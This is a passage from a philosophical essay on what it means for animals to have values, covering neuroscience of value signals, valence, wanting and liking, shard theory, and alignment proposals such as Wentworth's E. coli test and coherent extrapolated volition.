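The rat's choices can't show whether its impatience is one of its values or a fault in its planning, but looking at its brain might. If values are things inside an animal that help to produce its behaviour, we could look for them directly instead of inferring them from choices. The main proposals are to look for a signal that measures how much each option is worth, a feeling that something is good or bad, or learned influences on choice that operate only in some situations.

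### Neurons that follow the worth of juice

Most of the evidence for a value signal comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just behind the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded single neurons there while macaques chose between two juices. Symbols on either side of a screen showed the monkey which juices it could have and how much of each, and the monkey chose by moving its eyes.

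The researchers first had to find out how much one juice was worth to the monkey in terms of the other. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice but takes the grape only half the time when the alternative is three times as much apple. One unit of grape is then worth three units of apple. If value is proportional to quantity, two units of grape are worth 6 and four units of apple are worth 4, so the monkey should take the grape.

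Of the 931 neurons in the study, 505 (54%) fired differently depending on the offers. Fewer than 5% responded to which side a juice was on or which way the monkey looked. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others tracked only which juice it chose. A neuron that tracks the chosen value fires about equally for one unit of grape and three units of apple, so it can't be measuring the juice's volume or taste, and it seems to put different things on a single scale.

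A stable scale would also explain why most choices are transitive. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, found that the neurons' responses to a juice mostly stayed the same whichever juice it was paired with.

The signal also changes with the animal's needs. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about this region, neurons that respond to an odour associated with a juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* describes monkeys choosing between bundles of two rewards. As a monkey became full of one reward, it would give up less of the second to get more of the first, and its neurons stopped responding more strongly to bundles it had previously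 ranked higher. When the monkeys were not sated, recordings from as few as ten neurons could predict their choices with 80% accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that the signal affects choices and doesn't just accompany them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that a weak electric current in this region disrupted monkeys' comparisons between juices without altering the values of the offers.

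We could therefore define an animal's values as the amounts that signals like these assign to things when the signals help determine its choices. An animal that weights probabilities oddly, and so breaks the independence axiom, could still have values in this sense.

### Does the brain need a single scale?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally make choices by calculating values. They use "value" to mean an amount on a single scale that belongs to an option in its own right, not only in comparison with something else. They accept that a brain may be able to calculate such an amount when it has to, but argue that the evidence doesn't show that it does so by default.

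In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found more stable responses, but say that most studies found that responses depend on the alternatives. One explanation is that neurons scale their firing to the range of rewards on offer. A neuron that can fire at most 50 times a second might fire ten times for each unit of value when the best reward is worth 5, but only five times for each unit when the best reward is worth 10. Hayden and Niv prefer the simpler explanation that the neurons register a preference between the options. In that case, the neurons respond after the options have been compared, so they can't supply the values used in the comparison.

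Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether the neural signals are additive. If neurons measure value, their response to two symbols that each predict 0.1 ml of juice should match their response to a different symbol that predicts 0.2 ml. If they only distinguish one symbol from another, there is no reason to expect a match. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers identify value neurons by comparing their activity with the animal's choices, which also reflect things other than value. For example, drawing someone's attention to a snack can make them more likely to choose it, presumably without making it worth more to them. To show that a neuron tracks value and not mere preference, we would need a case where the two differ and an independent way to measure value. Hayden and Niv argue that no such measure exists. So if we find the impatient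 rat's value signals by assuming that its choices reflect its values, we can't use those signals to show that its choices were mistakes.

Hayden and Niv also describe how an animal could choose well without storing the value of each option. In the actor-critic model, a widely used model of learning, a "critic" learns to estimate how much reward a situation will bring and an "actor" learns how strongly to favour each action. Suppose a rat has four levers that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If it presses them equally often at first, the critic's estimate will approach 2.25 drops. The third lever yields 0.75 more than this, so the rat becomes more likely to press it, and less likely to press the first, which yields 1.25 less. As the rat improves, the critic's estimate rises towards 3. The actor's final weights for the four levers might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The rat then gets as much juice as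 possible, but the weights don't show that the second lever is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

People sometimes choose as though they had learned in this way. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes gave rewards, and between two that sometimes gave punishments. When participants were later offered the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. It had been the better option in its pair, and that seems to have influenced their choice more than the outcomes it led to.

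An animal might also use a rule of thumb, such as comparing options on their most important feature and considering another only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Rules like this can produce the choices that Allais described, and some circular preferences, without giving each option an overall score. The gray jays that compared raisins and distances may have used a similar rule.

These arguments cast doubt on the signal, but I don't think they cast much on whether animals have values. If a monkey took grape juice out of habit on Monday and calculated its value on Tuesday, it would be strange to say the monkey valued grape juice only on Tuesday. The location of the signal is uncertain too. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* describes an experiment in which rats kept choosing as before when part of the orbitofrontal cortex was inactivated. *Orbitofrontal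 cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or silencing the orbitofrontal cortex has had conflicting effects, and that several other regions carry similar signals. According to Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They think it mainly represents the structure of a task or environment.

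Even a perfect value signal would leave open whether the options matter to the animal. The toy car that steers towards light could have such a signal, a voltage proportional to the brightness of each option, and light still wouldn't seem to matter to it.

### Values in how an animal divides up its world

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, accepts that brains may learn from reward signals but thinks these signals contain only some of an agent's values. Before an agent can assign a value to anything, it has to divide its situation into possibilities. Someone deciding what to do tomorrow might ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay at home or go out. These questions give her different options to compare, so she may spend the day differently depending on which she asks, even if she cares about the same things.

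One way to judge such a division is by how useful it is. If c is a way of dividing up the world, its value of representation (VOR) is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of acting on the best plan the agent can make with c, and C(c) is the cost of using c. Imagine a robot that has to escape from a hedge maze, with a utility of 10 for escaping. It can do so with a floor plan that costs 1 to use, or a detailed model including the height of every hedge that costs 4. The floor plan is better, by 9 to 6. A robot that has to trim the hedges gets nothing done with the floor plan, so the figures are −1 and 6 if trimming is also worth 10. Someone who found hedge heights in a robot's map could therefore guess that its job was trimming.

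For these robots, the map only reflects what they already value. Aronowitz argues that people are different, because the way they divide up the world also depends on their language, culture and past. Her main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat with dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent. She counts this habit as part of what Masha values, because we can learn from it about values that Masha's current feelings and opinions don't reveal, and because it came from her earlier life rather than from what she finds rewarding now.

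She means her argument to cover other animals too, though her evidence comes from people. Suppose a retired sniffer dog no longer shows any interest in suitcases, but still learns much faster that treats are behind suitcases than that they are behind red objects. That would suggest that its old job still shapes how it categorises objects. But it seems a stretch to say that the dog still partly values suitcases. It could still distinguish them from other objects because they used to matter, without valuing them now.

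In reply to a similar objection, Aronowitz argues that treating such divisions as values gives people more ways to improve. Masha could stop dividing food into meat and dairy, or she could reconsider whether the old rules matter. A dog can't ask itself which of these to do, so this reason for counting the division as a value doesn't apply to dogs. The argument is still useful to experimenters, because an animal that fails to choose what it usually values may not have distinguished the options as the experimenters did.

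### Feelings of good and bad

A definition based on feeling seems to exclude the toy car. On this view, an animal values whatever it experiences, or expects to experience, with positive valence. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) compares two theories of what valence is.

Carruthers thinks valence represents how good or bad something is for an organism's survival and reproduction. An animal can represent this without a concept of goodness, just as it can see that one flock is larger than another without a concept of number. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward argue instead that valence is a command. On their view, a pleasant experience contains the instruction "more of this!" and an unpleasant one "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself.

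The theories differ on what an animal values. On Carruthers's theory, when a dog enjoys liver, the liver seems good to it. On the command theory, the dog's enjoyment directs it to get more of the experience of eating liver. If valence motivated everything the dog did, then on the command theory it would ultimately pursue only its own experiences, and would lose nothing if a device in its brain supplied them without the liver.

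Carruthers gives three main arguments against the command theory:

- *The commands do no work.* If an apple tastes better than an animal expected, the animal raises the value it attaches to apples. We can explain this by saying that it compared an expected value with an experienced one, without mentioning a command.
- *Valence is in the wrong part of the brain.* Commands to act should involve regions that plan and control movement. Positive valence instead involves the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, while negative valence involves the amygdala, the insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex.
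- *People look at horrible things.* Drivers stare at a gruesome accident although the sight is unpleasant. An instruction to have less of the experience should make them look away, whereas something bad is worth attending to.

The argument about the brain relies partly on the claim that the orbitofrontal cortex represents value, which Hayden and Niv dispute. The argument about accidents isn't decisive either, since drivers might look because curiosity's command to look is stronger than horror's command to look away. Carruthers's first argument seems the most persuasive, but it shows only that we don't need to posit the commands, and they might still exist.

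If we use Carruthers's own theory to define values, the definition has to depend on how good things seem to the animal, not on whether they actually help it survive. Rats eagerly drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. On his theory, their pleasure presumably misrepresents the saccharin as nourishing. The opposite mistake happens when an animal falls ill after eating something harmless and can't stand it afterwards. We would still naturally say that the rats value the saccharin and that the animal that fell ill no longer values the food.

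Carruthers also holds that valence need not be conscious. He thinks it can attach to unconscious memories and draw attention to them, and that it is present in almost any creature that can learn what is good or bad for it, including snails. If he is right, valence doesn't guarantee that an animal feels anything. A definition that excludes the toy car because it feels nothing would then have to require conscious valence, which is much harder to detect.

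### Wanting without liking

Pleasure and motivation usually occur together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have separated them in rats. To measure pleasure, or "liking", they put a solution into a rat's mouth and film its face. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their lips when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something bitter. Human babies react similarly. To measure motivation, or "wanting", the researchers observe what the rat approaches, works for or eats voluntarily.

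Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains. These rats no longer ate and would have starved without tube feeding. But when they tasted sugar, their faces showed as much liking as before. Conversely, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make rats eat more without any sign that they like the food more.

Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge (2020) activated neurons in the central amygdala when a rat came near a rod that gave electric shocks. Rats normally learn to avoid such a rod, but many of these rats kept returning to touch it despite repeated shocks. They seemed to want the rod even though it hurt them.

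Barlassina and Hayward see such results as a problem for Carruthers, because pleasure can apparently occur without any motivation to pursue its object. Carruthers replies that feelings like fear and hunger produce urges to act without going through valence. Valence instead affects behaviour when an animal compares possible outcomes or learns from what happens. So we should expect wanting without liking when such an urge is strong and the outcome isn't pleasant.

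Values could be defined by wanting or by liking, a choice that roughly matches the earlier distinction between felt desires and pleasant experiences. If values are whatever guides an animal's choices, wanting is the obvious candidate. Economists, and neuroscientists who use their methods, in effect adopt this definition, because they infer value from choice. But it would mean that Warlow's rats valued being shocked. If values are what matters to an animal, liking gives a more plausible answer about these rats and about the ones without dopamine. Tasting sugar still seemed to be good for the rats without dopamine, even though they would not cross the cage to get it.

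Defining values by liking also has problems. A rat can only like the sugar that is already in its mouth, whereas we usually think an animal can value something it doesn't have. Counting everything the rat would like if it got it could include foods it has never come across, so it would be better to count only things it already anticipates as pleasant. Facial expressions are also imperfect evidence of pleasure. Rats may feel nothing after surgery disconnects the brainstem from the rest of the brain, but in the 1970s Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that such rats still reacted to sweet and bitter tastes.

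### Trading pain against food

Another way to look for feelings is to see whether an animal will put up with harm in return for a benefit. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) offered bumblebees sugar water from feeders that were either unheated or heated to 55°C. The bees tended to avoid the heated feeders when all the feeders were equally sweet, but used them more when the unheated ones were less sweet. They relied on colours they had learned to associate with heat and sweetness, so they were not just pulling away by reflex on contact.

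Behaviour like this, called a motivational trade-off, suggests that something in the bee weighs heat against sugar, and it might be evidence that the heat hurts. But *C. elegans* also makes trade-offs. It will cross a barrier of harmful, highly concentrated solution to reach an attractive smell, especially when it is hungry. The circuit responsible involves only a few neurons, and many people doubt that it produces pain.

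The philosophers Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch discuss this problem in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* They think trade-offs can still be evidence of sentience, depending on what kind of trade-off an animal makes and what happens in its nervous system as it makes it. They also consider the objection that pain can interfere with an animal's ability to weigh its options. The animal that makes the best trade-offs is therefore not necessarily the one in most pain.

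A trade-off is better evidence that an animal compares things on a common scale than that it feels anything, because a simple circuit can subtract one input from another. If a bee remembered the heat, weighed it against rewards it had never encountered alongside heat, and later tended the part of its body that had touched the feeder, pain would be a more plausible explanation, though not the only one.

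### Emotions that mammals share

For mammals, we may not have to rely on behaviour alone, because their brains resemble ours. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay propose that human values combine three things: values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural change. They base the shared part on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in the older parts of the mammalian brain. He called them seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

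Panksepp's evidence included experiments in which electrically stimulating corresponding brain regions produced similar emotional behaviour in different species. Animals also worked to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off, which suggests that the stimulation was not just moving their muscles. Young rats still played together after losing their cortex, so play doesn't seem to depend on the parts of the brain most developed in people.

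If Sarma and Hay are right, a rat and a person value some things in nearly the same way, though the person has built a great deal on top of these. This would support the stronger reading of the claim that animals have "a version of values". But researchers disagree about whether emotions come in distinct, inborn kinds. Some also argue that a circuit can defend an animal against danger without producing fear, in which case shared circuits would not guarantee shared feelings.

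The systems also leave out much of what we want to know. A ewe and a human mother may both have a system for care, but the ewe cares for her own lamb and will often butt away other lambs. To tell which lamb she values, we would have to know what she has learned, not just that she has the system.

### Values that depend on the situation

*The shard theory of human values* (2022), by the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, treats this learning as the source of values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, activated by certain situations, so it is a context-bound value.

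Their main example is a baby who happens to get some juice. The sweetness is rewarding, and learning strengthens whatever in his brain led up to it, such as the impulse to reach for a pouch in front of him. At first this affects him only when he can see the pouch. As he learns more about the world, he may start to crawl towards the place where he last saw one, and later to make plans to get some. By then, learned influences steer him towards juice in different situations. Others steer him towards his toys or his parents, and what he does depends on which influences are active and how strong they are.

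On the context-bound account, a creature can have values without a fixed utility function. People care about their friends, food and comfort to different degrees at different times, and no one has written down a function that they all maximise. The same seems true of animals. A dog may guard its bowl fiercely in the kitchen but let other dogs take a biscuit in the park. On this account, something in the kitchen activates the dog's tendency to guard food, so we don't have to find one number for what food is worth to it in both places.

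Experiments on learning give some independent support for this. If a rat learns to press a lever for food in one chamber, then stops pressing in a second chamber where the lever gives no food, it will often start again when it returns to the first. Psychologists call this renewal. The rat retains what it learned in the first chamber, but its experience in the second makes the effect of that learning depend on where it is.

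One reply is that the more coherent parts of an animal's motivation tend to gain control over its behaviour. Lawrence Chan discusses a version of this idea in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022). Suppose someone wants to be healthy but also wants chocolate whenever it is nearby. Her concern for health still affects her when there is no chocolate around, so it can lead her to plan ahead and stop buying it. She would then face fewer situations in which she strongly wants chocolate. If this happened often enough, she would come to behave more like someone with a single set of goals.

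This may be a good prediction about people who plan ahead, but it is much weaker for most animals. The dog avoids the kitchen, but not because it disapproves of guarding its bowl. Natural selection can favour animals that waste less effort, but a well-adapted animal may still make circular choices, as the winter bird did. The process is far from complete even in people.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, surveyed experts for a 2023 essay on what he calls the hot mess theory of AI misalignment. He asked some to rank animals, people, organisations and AI systems by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence, meaning roughly how well their behaviour fits a single, consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. For example, a single ant ranked as more coherent than a human.

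The survey was small and measured opinions, not behaviour. It may be easier to imagine a single goal for an ant because we know so little about what else an ant does. But even if the experts were right that more intelligent creatures tend to be less coherent, hardly anyone would conclude that an ant has values and a person doesn't, or that an ant has more of them. Coherence would then be a poor measure of whether a creature has values.

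Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Alexander Hägele and colleagues on *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which measures incoherence directly in AI systems. They divide a system's error into bias, the part that is the same each time, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. We could apply this measure to a jay looking for a buried raisin. If the jay digs on average 3 cm to the left of the raisin, its squared bias is 9 cm². If the variance of its attempts is 16 cm², its incoherence is 16/(9 + 16) = 0.64.

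Hägele and colleagues found that AI systems' errors became more incoherent the longer the systems reasoned, and that larger systems were not reliably more coherent on hard tasks. Their measure of incoherence would be useful for animals too, but the experimenter must know what the animal is trying to do. If the jay was digging for a different raisin 3 cm to the left, what we called bias was not an error.

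The shard account's biggest weakness as a definition is that it includes too much and too little. If any learned influence on choice is a value, then the dog that still slinks off the sofa values being off it. Counting only influences that steer an animal towards something by different routes as circumstances change would make the account more plausible but less simple. And if values have to be learned, the account excludes inborn ones. Laboratory mice that have never met a fox freeze at a chemical found in fox droppings, so avoiding foxes seems to matter to them before they have learned anything about foxes.

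### A rat that keeps pressing

In a 1982 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others earned 500. He then fed some of the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill with injections of lithium chloride, until they would no longer eat the pellets. Finally he let the rats press the lever again but delivered no pellets, so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing led to.

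Among rats that no longer liked the pellets, those with less training pressed the lever less than rats that still liked them, while those with more training pressed about as much. If we put a pellet in front of one of these well-trained rats, it turns away, but if we put the rat in the chamber, it presses the lever that used to deliver pellets.

If values are signals in the brain, the answer depends on what the signals represent. The neurons Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded in monkeys respond to goods and not to movements. If rats have similar neurons, they would probably respond weakly to the pellets now, as the monkeys' neurons do to a juice they have had too much of, and the rat would not value the pellets. But its brain might also store a value for the act of pressing, which the illness did not affect because the rat was ill somewhere else. In that case, the rat would value pressing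 the lever without valuing the pellets. Hayden and Niv could say that neither value need exist and that the rat just has a strong tendency to press. On Aronowitz's view, the rat might still value something about the lever if it continues to divide the chamber into the lever and everything else.

If values are feelings, the rat doesn't value the pellets, because they disgust it. It might enjoy pressing, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it does. If values are instead what Berridge calls wanting, as opposed to liking, the answer depends on whether the rat would also do something new to get the pellets, such as pulling a chain. It should if it wants them, but not if it presses only out of habit. The well-trained rat probably presses only out of habit, whereas Warlow's rats, which came back to a rod that hurt them, seem closer to wanting the rod.

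On the shard account, the chamber activates an influence on the rat's behaviour that reward built up over hundreds of presses. If any such influence is a value, the rat values pressing when it is in the chamber but not when it is in its home cage. If a value must also steer the animal flexibly towards something, the pressing may not qualify, because the rat would press even if pressing led to nothing it would eat.

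Our choice of definition would also affect how we treat the rat. If only feelings count, removing the lever takes nothing from the rat unless it becomes frustrated or had enjoyed pressing. If every context-bound influence counts, we would be preventing the rat from doing something it values, even if it never notices that the lever is gone. Reconnecting the lever so that it delivers pellets again would give the rat what it was working for, but it would leave the pellets in the tray.

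## What would it mean to satisfy the values of a dog, a worm or a bacterium?

The rat that keeps pressing is hard to help because its habits conflict with its tastes. Even an adviser with unlimited knowledge and resources would have to choose which to satisfy. *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* poses the same problem for a much simpler creature. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, posted it in December 2018 under the name johnswentworth. He asks readers to put some E. coli under a microscope, zoom in until they can see four or five cells, and satisfy the values of those particular cells.

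Wentworth is ultimately interested in people, whose values might be just as hard for a far more capable AI system to identify. But we can also take the test literally and ask what serving a bacterium would involve. He expects readers to try to avoid the task in three ways.

### Serving five bacteria

The first is to say that the cells want only to reproduce as fast as possible, which would make the adviser's job easy. In warm broth, E. coli can divide about every twenty minutes, so if the broth never ran out, one cell would have 2⁷² descendants after a day, or nearly five sextillion.

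Wentworth replies that evolution selects for reproduction, but that this isn't what the cell values. Selection keeps whatever machinery led to more descendants in the past, even if nothing in that machinery refers to descendants. E. coli swims towards the sugar galactose, which it can eat. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that it also swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't use, such as D-fucose, which binds to the same receptor as galactose. Swimming towards D-fucose doesn't help the cell reproduce. Wentworth thinks the adviser should serve these "frozen-in" tendencies, even in surroundings where they no longer help the cell to multiply. Similarly, few people would want an adviser to ignore everything they cared about and maximise their number of grandchildren.

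Evolution can even favour behaviour that kills the cell. Some E. coli burst and release a toxin that kills rival strains but spares close relatives. Bursting can spread the cell's genes, but the adviser was supposed to be helping the cell itself.

The second way out is the coherence objection. Wentworth answers that people aren't consistent either, but he doesn't say how the adviser should deal with inconsistency. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, suggests some ways, using the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could give this person whatever they would choose from all three, or whatever they would enjoy most. We could let them choose for themselves and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Or we could work out what they would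 ask for if someone explained that their preferences were circular.

The first three suggestions would also work for the worms with circular preferences among three odours, though the second would require some measure of enjoyment. When offered all three odours at once, most of the worms chose diacetyl, so an adviser could provide that. Only the fourth requires a creature that can understand an explanation. Inconsistent preferences therefore make an animal harder to help, but not impossible to help.

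The third response is the reflection objection, to which Wentworth replied that human reflection has limits too. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that people at least have preferences about which wiser versions of themselves to trust. He accepted that the human process might stall after the obvious improvements, or might lead somewhere crazy, but he thought that failing with bacteria would tell us little about whether either would happen.

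Wentworth himself replied that anyone baffled by a single cell can't judge the human process either. This seems half right. To judge whether a chain of wiser selves has gone wrong, we need some idea of what it should preserve, which we lack for the cell. But a person can object to what a wiser self proposes, and this gives us evidence we can't get from a bacterium.

In another comment, Gordon Seidoh Worley doubted that people have such preferences. He suspected that they look back on whatever happened and describe it as a decision. If so, someone who claims to trust a wiser self may be making the preference up on the spot. Still, we could check what people say against what they later do and regret.

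One commenter tried to pass the test by proposing a procedure. Researchers would isolate each of the cell's 1,000 to 4,000 kinds of protein, list its effects inside the cell, and keep the effects that ten or more proteins produce. They would then map which effects cause which others. A condition with many causes and few effects would probably be something the cell values for its own sake, while one with few causes and many effects would be a means to something else. The proposal is definite, but waste heat seems to meet its criterion for something valued for its own sake. Thousands of reactions in the cell release heat, and most of it drifts away without doing much, so E. coli might be counted as valuing the warming of its surroundings.

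Another commenter suggested just keeping the cells alive and fed. A sensible adviser would probably do that, but the idea comes from our view of what is good for living things, not from anything we have learned from the cells.

### What would a dog want if it knew more?

Wentworth's adviser could try to work out what a creature would want if it understood its situation better. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what someone wants in this sense their volition. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we hope to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It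 should act only where our wishes agree well enough, and extrapolate them in the way we would wish.

Correcting for a dog's mistaken beliefs is an easy part of working out what it wants. If a dog scratches at the left-hand cupboard for its ball, but the ball is in the right-hand one, it wants us to open the right-hand one. Similarly, the worms that went hungry at 20°C now avoid that temperature, but if there is now plenty of food at 20°C, a worm that knew this would presumably head there.

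Other parts of Yudkowsky's proposal don't work for a dog. He imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to stop hating anyone. The AI should ask whether Fred wants this hatred to count before deciding what he would want, and should then leave the murder out. A dog may hate the dog next door just as much, but it has no opinion about whether its hatred should count and no wish to stop hating.

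Some people conclude that asking for a dog's extrapolated volition is a mistake, because a dog has no wishes about how anyone should extrapolate its wishes. Others reply that we can extrapolate the volition of a simple creature like a worm, but that doing so makes no difference. People's values change as they learn and grow, so we have to ask where they would end up, whereas a worm's goals hardly change. Each side is partly right, but about a different part of the definition. Knowing more would change where a worm went, because it can be wrong about where the food is, even if it wanted the same things as before. But the part of the definition about which wants a creature would keep doesn't apply to a worm, because it can't have a view about that.

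In most of the difficult cases, the problem is how much the animal would have to know. A dog that has been sick after eating a certain food may learn to avoid it, so it is reasonable to ask what a dog would do if it knew that chocolate would make it ill. To accept a vaccination because it prevents disease, a dog would have to understand infection and care about its health next year. Yudkowsky calls this kind of gap *distance*, and measures it by how hard it would be to explain someone's volition to them. We can't explain anything to a dog, but we could ask instead whether it could learn the relevant fact from experience. By that measure, the distance would be much shorter for chocolate than for vaccination.

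He also suggests trusting a distant extrapolation more as a reason to avoid something than as a reason to bring something about. This seems a good rule for dogs, because we can keep them away from chocolate without committing ourselves to whatever a dog with human-level understanding would ask for.

Without a rule like this, extrapolating an animal's values can turn into redesigning the animal. Someone might try to build a paradise for dogs by making them immortal and more intelligent, removing their rivalries, and teaching them to enjoy art. The dogs might have no complaints afterwards, but this wouldn't show that they had wanted the changes, because the changes would have replaced dogs that wanted extra meat and the best place on the sofa with dogs that wanted different things.

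### A council for the preferences of ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines what would happen if humans devoted themselves to what ants want, understood in terms of the ants' own concepts. The scenario is an analogy for what might happen to people if AI became far more intelligent than they are, but his stories also show how hard it would be to serve an ant.

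In the first story, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could ask them to, and when an infection arrives, the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near an ant colony, so they farm anteaters and release them there. In the third, the humans study disease but may only take actions that an ant could recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its nest, but they can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

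In the last story, the humans have a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. It decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly, and the humans build spaceships for them. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about whether ants would want this, because an ant that could understand the offer would be very different from real ants. The Council might give up and just maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. He thinks that decision would depend more on the Council's ideas about what is good for ants than on anything the ants want.

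The antifungal drug seems a much easier case than the spaceship because it would improve on something ants already do, and the spaceship wouldn't. Ants groom fungal spores off each other and carry away their dead, which keeps infection down. We can see why a drug that does this better would help them without imagining an ant with new interests.

People who want AI systems to treat animals well often start from human principles rather than the animals' own values. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* asks which principles to teach, from general compassion to specific farming policies. Its writer is about 85% confident that an AI should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness in all sentient minds, but worries that something else, such as autonomy, might matter more. We could answer this question about how we should treat animals without determining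 what any particular hen wants.

### Extrapolating every sentient being

Yudkowsky's proposal covers only humans alive now. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, would extend it to all sentient beings, including future ones as they come into existence. Without changing the animals themselves, the AI would build a detailed model of each mind and improve the model's knowledge and reasoning. It would then act on whatever wishes the improved models shared.

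He replies to the objection that animals can't reflect by pointing out that people can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. In both cases the improvements would supply the missing abilities. He thinks we shouldn't leave squirrels out just because we can't predict what an improved squirrel would want.

Arbital gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out. We might be wrong to think that they matter morally, and including them from the start would make that mistake permanent. If we are right, our own extrapolated volitions will include concern for their welfare anyway. They might also have alarming wishes, such as to rule as god-emperors over other animals that suffer. And they aren't among the parties who have to agree to the project, so leaving them out won't start a fight over who controls the future.

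Moret answers the first point with a comparison. Suppose a company extrapolated only the wishes of its chief executive, or only those of men, and said that the improved executive or men would surely take care of everyone else. The people left out would have good reason to object. He thinks animals have an even better reason, given how people treat them on farms. As for the god-emperors, their victims' wishes would count too, and few wishes are stronger than the wish to escape intense suffering.

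Arbital concedes that its first two arguments, taken alone, would also justify leaving out most people, so it relies heavily on the third. But it includes small children and people who have never heard of AI, partly because ignoring them would be unfair, and Moret sees no reason why the same shouldn't apply to animals. In any case, the third argument is about who has the power to object, and a dog's lack of political influence is no evidence about whether it has values.

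Another difficulty is how many animals there are. There are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about two and a half million for each person. If every individual counted equally, the interests of ants would outweigh ours whenever they conflicted. We could weight each being by how likely it is to be sentient and how strong its interests are, but somebody would have to set those weights without the ants being able to check them.

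An AI that tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted could also distort the result by creating huge numbers of minds with trivial wishes and granting those wishes. Moret avoids this by counting only the beings that exist at the time of each decision.

He claims only to have found strong reasons for his proposal, which other reasons might outweigh. A system designed to care about a vast range of minds might create many of them and then fail to detect their suffering. A sign error could make it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants. Pushing for the proposal might also provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

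A further problem is that we have to choose which improvements to make. Suppose one model of a squirrel has a better memory and the ability to plan, while another also has sympathy for other squirrels. The first might want every nut in the wood, and the second might want to share them. People need improving too, but a person could have at least some say in which changes would make her wiser, whereas nothing about the squirrel shows which model represents its values. Moret's proposal is more plausible when it relies on the wish to avoid pain, but a squirrel already has that wish without any extrapolation.

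### A mouse with an electrode

Vakus Drake, the commenter who thought mice were a better example than bacteria, also thought we could easily satisfy a mouse by stimulating the reward system in its brain, which is known as *wireheading*. He claimed that a mouse's mind isn't complex enough for it to want anything beyond its own experiences, so wireheading would give it everything it values. He made an exception for more intelligent, social animals such as crows and primates, which may care about what others feel.

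Rodents will work for electrical stimulation of the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever that sent a small current into certain parts of their brains. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) gave rats an hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some pressed the stimulation lever so much that they starved.

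If an animal's values are whatever it chooses, these rats valued the current more than food. But that assumes the current didn't impair their decision-making, and it may have. A utility function fitted to their lever presses would describe their behaviour equally well in either case.

If values are pleasant feelings, wireheading satisfies a mouse only if it feels good, and pressing the lever doesn't prove that it does. Rats can want something without liking it, so the current may keep an animal wanting more without enjoying it. If values are wants in this sense, the electrode may be a very bad way to satisfy them, because it would keep creating a want without ever satisfying it.

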